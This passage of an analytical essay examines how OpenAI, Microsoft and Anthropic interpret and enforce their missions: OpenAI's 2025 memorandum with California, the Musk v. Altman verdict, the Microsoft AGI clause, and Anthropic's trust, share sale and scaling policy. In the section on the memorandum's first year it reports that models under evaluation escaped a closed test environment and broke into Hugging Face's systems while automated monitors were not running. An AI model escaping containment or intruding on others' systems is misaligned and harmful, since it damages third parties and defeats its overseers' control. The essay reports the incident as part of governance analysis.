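The lawyers' restatement of the mission is less convincing. They quoted the Charter accurately, but four pages later they described the supposedly unchanged mission as being "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. Greg Brockman, its president, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If the mission is to develop AGI, OpenAI fails when someone else develops it first, and almost anything that helps it compete can count as serving humanity.

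The lawyers also wrote that OpenAI had always subordinated profit to the mission. Elsewhere in the letter they acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. So the mission lost its priority over profit, although its wording stayed the same.

### The memorandum with California

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on a list of commitments from OpenAI. Jennings issued a similar statement for Delaware the next day. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

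Clause 3 provides that the PBC's mission will be identical to the nonprofit's, and that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate will remain its mission "as of the Recapitalization". This stopped OpenAI from adopting a new purpose in the restructuring, as the December 2024 plan might have allowed, but it does not clearly prevent changes to the wording in later years.

Under clause 4, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The clause clearly requires OpenAI only to publish the document. On a narrow reading, OpenAI complies by keeping the Charter online, while on a broader one, it has told a regulator which principles it will use, and the regulator relied on that statement. Jennings's office took the broader view, announcing that the PBC would be "using the principles" in the Charter. One of its lawyers told the Financial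 Times that the Charter was among the key concessions. OpenAI could still say that it uses the principles as general guidance, and the memorandum does not require it to give notice before editing the Charter.

Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without weighing shareholders' financial interests or anything else. This rule is part of the PBC's certificate and is much stronger than a PBC's ordinary duty to balance interests. However, the memorandum does not define a safety or security issue, except to include the work of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The mission is also vague enough to justify decisions that serve commercial interests. A director who thinks that delaying a release would let a less careful company take the lead can vote for release because it benefits humanity. OpenAI's lawyers had used much the same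 reasoning about raising capital.

Clauses 9 and 11 give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, which a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is to set out. The committee can demand precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Clause 10 keeps the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the PBC's board. The committee's power is concrete, because an outsider could check whether it had stopped a release. Its power over models still being trained or tested is less explicit, because clause 9 gives it oversight of "model development" but clause 11 mentions halting only releases.

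Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the mission in the PBC's certificate, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the attorney general time to object or sue, but not a veto. For the mission, the clause covers only changes to the text, so OpenAI's directors could decide that "benefits all of humanity" now means something different without giving notice.

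Still, this is stronger supervision than most purpose clauses receive. Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can only complain to an elected official.

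### What the critics say was won and lost

Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the result with both the earlier structure and OpenAI's first proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
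| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | Safety decisions, and appointing and removing directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Pledge to stop and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent, no profits above caps | 26 per cent, no profits above caps, plus a warrant |

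The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. It most regretted that the nonprofit would lose its governance of AGI, because in 2019 OpenAI had presented its commercial subsidiary as a means to that end. It also worried about the warrant, which gives the nonprofit more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee responsible for slowing dangerous releases would therefore belong to an organisation with a reason to want fast growth.

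The nonprofit's control is also weaker than its appointment power suggests. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, and the PBC's shareholders can remove up to a third of that board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

The coalition counted the Charter's pledge as kept. OpenAI had written that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The coalition valued the pledge because it implies that the mission can require OpenAI not to build AGI. But it conceded that the pledge would bind the PBC legally only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which it is not.

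Even if the pledge were in the certificate, it would be largely self-judging. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was aligned and careful enough, and how close it was to building AGI, and the two would then work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI distrusted its rivals, it would never have to find that one of them qualified.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, asked a federal court in August 2024 to hold the company to its original purpose. He had left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. According to a filing by OpenAI (2026), his complaint had 26 claims, and four of those against OpenAI were set for trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Musk dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

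The charitable trust claim was the one about the mission. Musk argued that he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into an enormously valuable business. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Musk's lawyers also cited Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's witnesses said that Musk had wanted control of the company and had abandoned it when his co-founders refused.

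The two sides disputed whether Musk was entitled to sue. Bonta's office had refused in 2025 to let him sue on the state's behalf. Musk then relied on a California statute that, he argued, allows donors solicited by a charity to act when it misuses the money. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that the two sides were still contesting this point during the trial.

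On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

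The time limit for bringing a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not learn of it, until a 2023 investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI answered that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019.

A time limit of this kind makes gradual change hard to challenge. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have pointed to the caps and the nonprofit's control as proof that the mission was safe. When he sued in 2024, the company could argue that he should have objected in 2019. The jury may still have been right, because Musk had been close to the company and had followed its plans. But anyone who wants to enforce a vague purpose has to challenge an early step, when the evidence of a breach is weakest.

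OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was "not a technical decision". It was substantive in that jurors weighed evidence about what Musk knew and when, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI held a charitable trust or breached it. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He may struggle because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No appeals court has yet ruled, and the verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties.

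### Benefit as access

Altman published his five principles on 26 April 2026, the day before the trial began. They are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeated the mission word for word but did not mention the Charter or the pledge to stop competing.

The passage closest to the pledge is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve slowing down, but it does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

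Under the new principles, benefit mainly means access. Altman wrote that OpenAI's goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", because the alternative is a few companies controlling superintelligence. He also used the mission to justify spending, writing that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small, and building data centres around the world, were "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a third phase for the company, after research and then products (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). Its goals are to automate AI research, to speed up the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

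In 2023, the nonprofit was to govern AGI for humanity, but by 2026 OpenAI was to supply it to people, usually as customers. Governments have had a similar disagreement over the Outer Space Treaty, with some reading "the benefit of all countries" as an opportunity to take part and others as a share in the gains.

Altman can point to OpenAI's first tax filing, in which it already wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to the Charter, in which it promised not to help concentrate power unduly. Giving hundreds of millions of people a capable free tool is a benefit, and arguably a larger one than publishing research papers. But "evenly" has no clear counterpart in the 2026 principles. Altman and Pachocki want everyone to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity, and Altman leaves it to governments to consider new economic models.

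Much of this change fits the definition of drift. The wording has been stable since 2018, but OpenAI has moved its meaning towards selling AI widely and spending heavily to do so, which it wanted to do anyway. The attorneys general approved the restructuring independently and could have refused it. But they approved a structure, six months before Altman published the new principles, and did not rule on what counts as a benefit. The board removed open source from the certificate by amendment, so that change was not drift in the sense used here.

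Under his fifth principle, adaptability, Altman expects to revise the principles and promises that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why". A public explanation would give the attorneys general something to object to. However, OpenAI told them that its Charter describes the principles it will use, and it has not explained how Altman's list relates to the Charter.

### The memorandum's first year

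In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI described its new structure as having "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Most of the published assessments come from its critics. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 commitments individually. It rated five as compliant, eight as presumed compliant, one as partly compliant, three as potentially noncompliant and one as uncertain. It left the other two open because their deadlines had not passed.

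The best evidence that the agreement is working came from Musk's trial. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee.

An incident in July was a harder test. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's automated monitors did not run on these evaluations, and the company took a week to realise that its own models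 were behind the attack.

The coalition cited the incident when it rated clause 8 as potentially noncompliant. That rating goes further than the evidence, because clause 8 limits what directors may consider, and a serious safety failure does not show that any director was thinking about shareholders. Outsiders cannot tell whether any director was, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. The incident also involved unreleased models, over which the committee's power is least explicit. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. In September the company rated its next model, Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which it said required stronger safeguards before release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

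The other two potentially noncompliant ratings were for resources and board independence. The PBC must supply the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the coalition found no public evidence of staff assigned to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety", which is an odd description given that the nonprofit's committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

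OpenAI met another commitment about six weeks early. Clause 14 required it to appoint, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Two of its 11 directors now sit only on its board and not the PBC's.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics a year after the agreement, graded OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Some of its criticism overstates what the agreement requires. For example, it claims that the nonprofit must properly staff the safety committee, but clause 13 obliges the PBC to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires. If they disagree about what that is, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC is therefore not in breach if the nonprofit never asks for staff.

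Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The PBC had not published one by September 2026, and none appears to have come out since, although the restructuring's first anniversary was on 28 October. The clause does not specify the report's contents, so OpenAI could satisfy it with figures on ChatGPT's users and the Foundation's grants. The coalition wants the report to cover the safety committee's decisions and what OpenAI has done to prepare to carry out its pledge to assist a rival.

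The officials responsible for enforcing the agreement have so far said little about it. In May a coalition of community groups asked Bonta to revisit it before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. His office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety from OpenAI and Anthropic. The share sale, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner, would add many more shareholders with a financial interest in how the directors interpret the mission. If the sale changes the nonprofit's special rights, Bonta's office should receive 21 days' notice.

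## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's mission depends on the term AGI, and from 2019 so did its most important contract. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman wrote in the announcement that building a product to pay for computing power would have changed OpenAI's focus. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

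Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms with OpenAI did not cover AGI, and OpenAI decided when AGI had been attained. Fortune (2024) quoted a description of the company's structure that reads "the board determines when we've attained AGI". This was the nonprofit's board, so the clause gave practical effect to OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. The clause was also self-judging, and unusually, the party that judged had a public mission while the party at risk was one of the world's richest companies. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found the concession easy to make because AGI seemed remote.

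### Measuring "most economically valuable work"

The 2019 contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost exactly the Charter's definition. This wording works much better as a statement of ambition than as a test of whether one company still owes another money.

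A system might outperform people at all work done on a computer but at no manual work. With computer work at 45 per cent of working hours and 60 per cent of wages (both figures are invented), the system would be AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours. "Most" could also refer to the work that customers actually hand over. Hospitals, courts and insurers might insist that a person make the decisions, so the system might do only a tenth of the work it could do and fall far short on this measure.

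The wage measure is also unstable. If the system is cheap, pay for computer work will probably fall. If that pay halved and nothing else changed, computer work's share of all wages would fall from 60 per cent to about 43 per cent, and a system that had counted as AGI would no longer qualify.

Reuters raises similar questions, including which people the system has to outperform and whether anyone can measure its performance before companies use it widely. The 2019 announcement also contains a different description of AGI, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each at the level of a world expert. A system could meet that description by mastering fields such as physics, law and music and still be unable to do most paid work.

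The two chief executives have also set different bars for AGI. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that few people had noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said earlier that year that claiming AGI would be "senseless benchmark hacking", and that the real test was the world economy growing by 10 per cent. Both may have been sincere, but each answer suited the speaker's company, because a lower bar would free OpenAI from Microsoft's claims sooner.

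### The $100 billion definition

The companies signed another agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported some of its terms, based on investors' documents. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the new definition of AGI kept the idea of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work and added a financial condition. As The Information described the condition, OpenAI had to have systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

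This moved the balance towards Microsoft. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI, but now only if a system met a financial threshold, and the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The threshold was still open to some argument, because a system may be capable of earning $100 billion before it has earned anything, so someone has to forecast its earnings.

The figure made commercial sense because it protected the early investors from a board that might declare AGI before those investors had any prospect of being paid. But it measured what a system could earn, whereas OpenAI had excluded AGI from the licence because of what such a system could do to the world. A dangerous system with no obvious customers would have remained within Microsoft's licence.

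The 2023 definition also changed what OpenAI's public promise meant. Altman told Congress that year that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and the only definition his listeners had was the Charter's. If The Information's account is right, the contract reserved nothing until a system could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. Both companies agreed to the change, so between them it was an ordinary amendment, but for the public it resembled drift because a private contract narrowed the promise in the investors' favour while its wording stayed the same.

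### The expert panel

By 2025 the two companies were arguing about the clause. OODA Loop, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could use its power to declare AGI as leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft feared a premature declaration.

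Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*.

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, the same day as the restructuring. If OpenAI declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) also reported that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

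The licence to later models was a bigger change than the panel. In 2019 AGI was the only thing excluded from Microsoft's licence, and six years later Microsoft had a licence to use it. A declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and could have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030. These terms were valuable, but they mostly governed how the two companies divided the business.

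The panel was the first reviewing body to have a say in what AGI meant, and it would have protected Microsoft from a premature declaration. The announcement described it in one sentence and did not specify who would appoint the experts or which definition they would apply. It also mentioned no way to bring a case to the panel before OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. This gave the public more reason to worry than Microsoft, because an unannounced AGI would be harder to regulate, while Microsoft's exclusive rights and payments lasted until a declaration.

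Neither chief executive seemed attached to the term "AGI". The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define what that meant when the time came.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including a planned $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement was probably meant to reassure Microsoft's shareholders and customers. Outsiders could not tell what had stayed the same, because the companies had not published the current definition.

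Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that some of Amazon's funding for OpenAI might depend on the company either going public or achieving AGI. Altman told CNBC around the same time that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stopped at AGI, because it was a "near-term thing". The two accounts are compatible, since achieving AGI would release Amazon's money instead of ending an agreement.

### Removal in April 2026

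Two months later the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, as Musk's trial began, that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison interpreted the quoted phrase as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause had been removed.

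| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud for developers' access, until AGI | On any cloud, though products normally launch on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20 per cent of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
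| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20 per cent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on its cloud | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Amazon and a limit on what it owed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of Microsoft's own payments to OpenAI as compensation for losing exclusivity. The payments and the licence no longer depended on anyone deciding what AGI was.

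The companies said they wanted a simpler partnership, based on "flexibility, certainty, and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly". They did not say that the definition of AGI had proved unworkable. The Decoder, again relying on The Information, gives a more immediate cause. OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this might breach its contract with OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company.

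The wish for certainty is still plausible. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company that might stop paying out a fifth of its revenue at an unpredictable date.

### Why the contract became precise and the mission did not

OpenAI and Microsoft each stood to lose billions of dollars if the other's reading prevailed. OpenAI could also threaten to declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft could hold up the restructuring or go to court. The vague term therefore put both companies at risk. In less than seven years they tied it to a number, agreed on a third party to judge whether it had been met, and then stopped using it.

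Other industries have done something similar. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers when a disaster strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their bond covered. Later bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given location. Drug companies buying experimental treatments often make part of the price depend on regulatory approval by a certain date. OpenAI and Microsoft ended up with dates and a cap, which are even easier to check.

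The people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit have no comparable power. They cannot withhold consent to a restructuring, and OpenAI loses no revenue if they disagree about what "benefits all of humanity" means. The attorneys general can bargain for the public, and did in 2025, but they have many other duties and no money at stake.

Musk's trial might have tested the term AGI in public, but the judge limited the case to whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. She barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* (2026).

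The public probably lost little in April 2026, because the most important protection had already gone. The clause had originally kept AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but the October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft a licence to it. Even before that, only the two companies could enforce the clause, and other people could not read its definition of AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, which could have distorted a judgement that matters to everyone. The end of exclusivity lets customers buy OpenAI's models from more than one cloud provider, a benefit of the kind Altman emphasises.

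The clearest loss is the panel, which might one day have independently determined whether a particular system was AGI, however its members were chosen. That finding would have been useful outside the contract, because OpenAI's mission is about AGI and its Charter pledges to assist a careful rival that is close to building it. Without the panel, OpenAI decides for itself when the mission or the pledge applies.

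## Anthropic's and Google's commitments

Like OpenAI, Anthropic interprets its own purpose, but it has given a group of outsiders the power to choose most of its directors. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

"Long-term" makes this purpose especially hard to test, because directors can defend almost any decision by citing benefits that have not arrived yet. The purpose also includes developing AI. OpenAI could fulfil its Charter by helping someone else build AGI, whereas Anthropic's directors would have to argue that "responsibly" can sometimes mean not building a system. That is a fair reading, but the certificate does not specify when it applies.

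### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A PBC's directors may weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the company's reason for creating the trust in 2023. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it is a "purpose trust", which pursues a purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries. The company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but the lawyers do not list members of the public among those who can.

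The trust gained its powers in stages and has been slow to use them. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust now appoints four of the board's seven directors. Its appointees held a majority for only a few weeks, between the fourth appointment in April 2026 and Kreps's resignation in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

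The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must also notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit this September.

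### Who controls what after the share sale

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, divides the stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
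| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

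The founders keep their 50.1 per cent however many shares Anthropic issues. They would keep it even after giving away 98 per cent of their own stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a majority of them cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the public's votes. It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

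In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the certificate in force in 2024, one way to do this required 75 per cent of the votes, rising to 85 per cent in November 2025, and the agreement of three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five that meant four directors, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to agree.

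Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026. In the new text, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. If that is right, outside investors can no longer weaken the trust by themselves, but the people who run Anthropic can. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but with about 240 million shares would still keep stock worth about 4 billion dollars at the offer price.

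Anthropic told investors that its mission could conflict with profit. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes the company's warning, in an early copy of the filing, that decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the share price. Anthropic also warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would normally not change any result.

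These warnings protect the company more than the mission. An investor who has read them will struggle to complain that Anthropic gave up profit for safety, but Anthropic has not promised to do so. Experts told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, explained that the PBC form does give directors more discretion. Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner, but a PBC's directors could have weighed that objection.

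Anthropic's one commitment that outsiders can measure is the 846.8 million shares it put into a public benefit fund. The shares were about 5 per cent of the company and worth about 70 billion dollars at the offer price.

The listing also allowed more shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. Before that, Delaware law required a 2 per cent stake, which was worth about 19 billion dollars at Anthropic's valuation in May. Now a stake worth 2 million dollars, or about 24,000 shares, is enough. A pension fund or a safety campaign with wealthy supporters could bring a case, though PBC law would give the directors' decision broad protection in court.

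### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made "responsibly" more specific in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy sets out which safety measures Anthropic must have in place before it develops or releases stronger models. The early versions used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needed Level 3 protection against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence of the first version, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outruns its safety procedures.

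Anthropic loosened these rules over several versions. In 2023 it expected to relax them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI towards catastrophe. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025 it narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard.

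Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone, which is to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with some external review. Any delay now depends partly on what competitors are doing, which an appendix covers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

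Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also acknowledged that its policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly. It could point to some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and California and New York had written the idea into law.

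The argument about competitors is serious, because if a careful company pauses and the others do not, a less careful one will build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it seemed to hold despite them, though the word "implicitly" left room for doubt about whether it did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself to the mast. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was doing so.

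Anthropic changed the policy's words openly, so this was an amendment, not drift. Under its rules, the board approved such changes after consulting the trust, whose appointees were not yet a majority of the board that February. The certificate's wording stayed the same, but Anthropic's reading of "responsibly" has moved towards what a company in a race would prefer, which is closer to drift. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October filing, where Anthropic treated slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together.

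### The limits on military use

Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Defense Department was using Claude on classified networks under an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars, and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Officials answered that the law already governed such uses, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

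President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. Officials had previously used such measures mainly against foreign suppliers. Anthropic challenged both sanctions in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic needs some of that ability to enforce any limit on how customers use Claude.

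Anthropic kept a specific limit and lost the government's business as a result. It told the court that the sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Anthropic also benefited when Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, but it could not have counted on this when it refused to drop the limit.

The limits named two uses, and the customer demanded that Anthropic remove the limits, so the company could not quietly give way by reinterpreting them. They also put only one large customer at risk, while a pause in training could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers. The limit on weapons was not meant to be permanent either. Amodei's stated reason for it was that current models were not reliable enough, and a later model might be.

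### Google deletes its list

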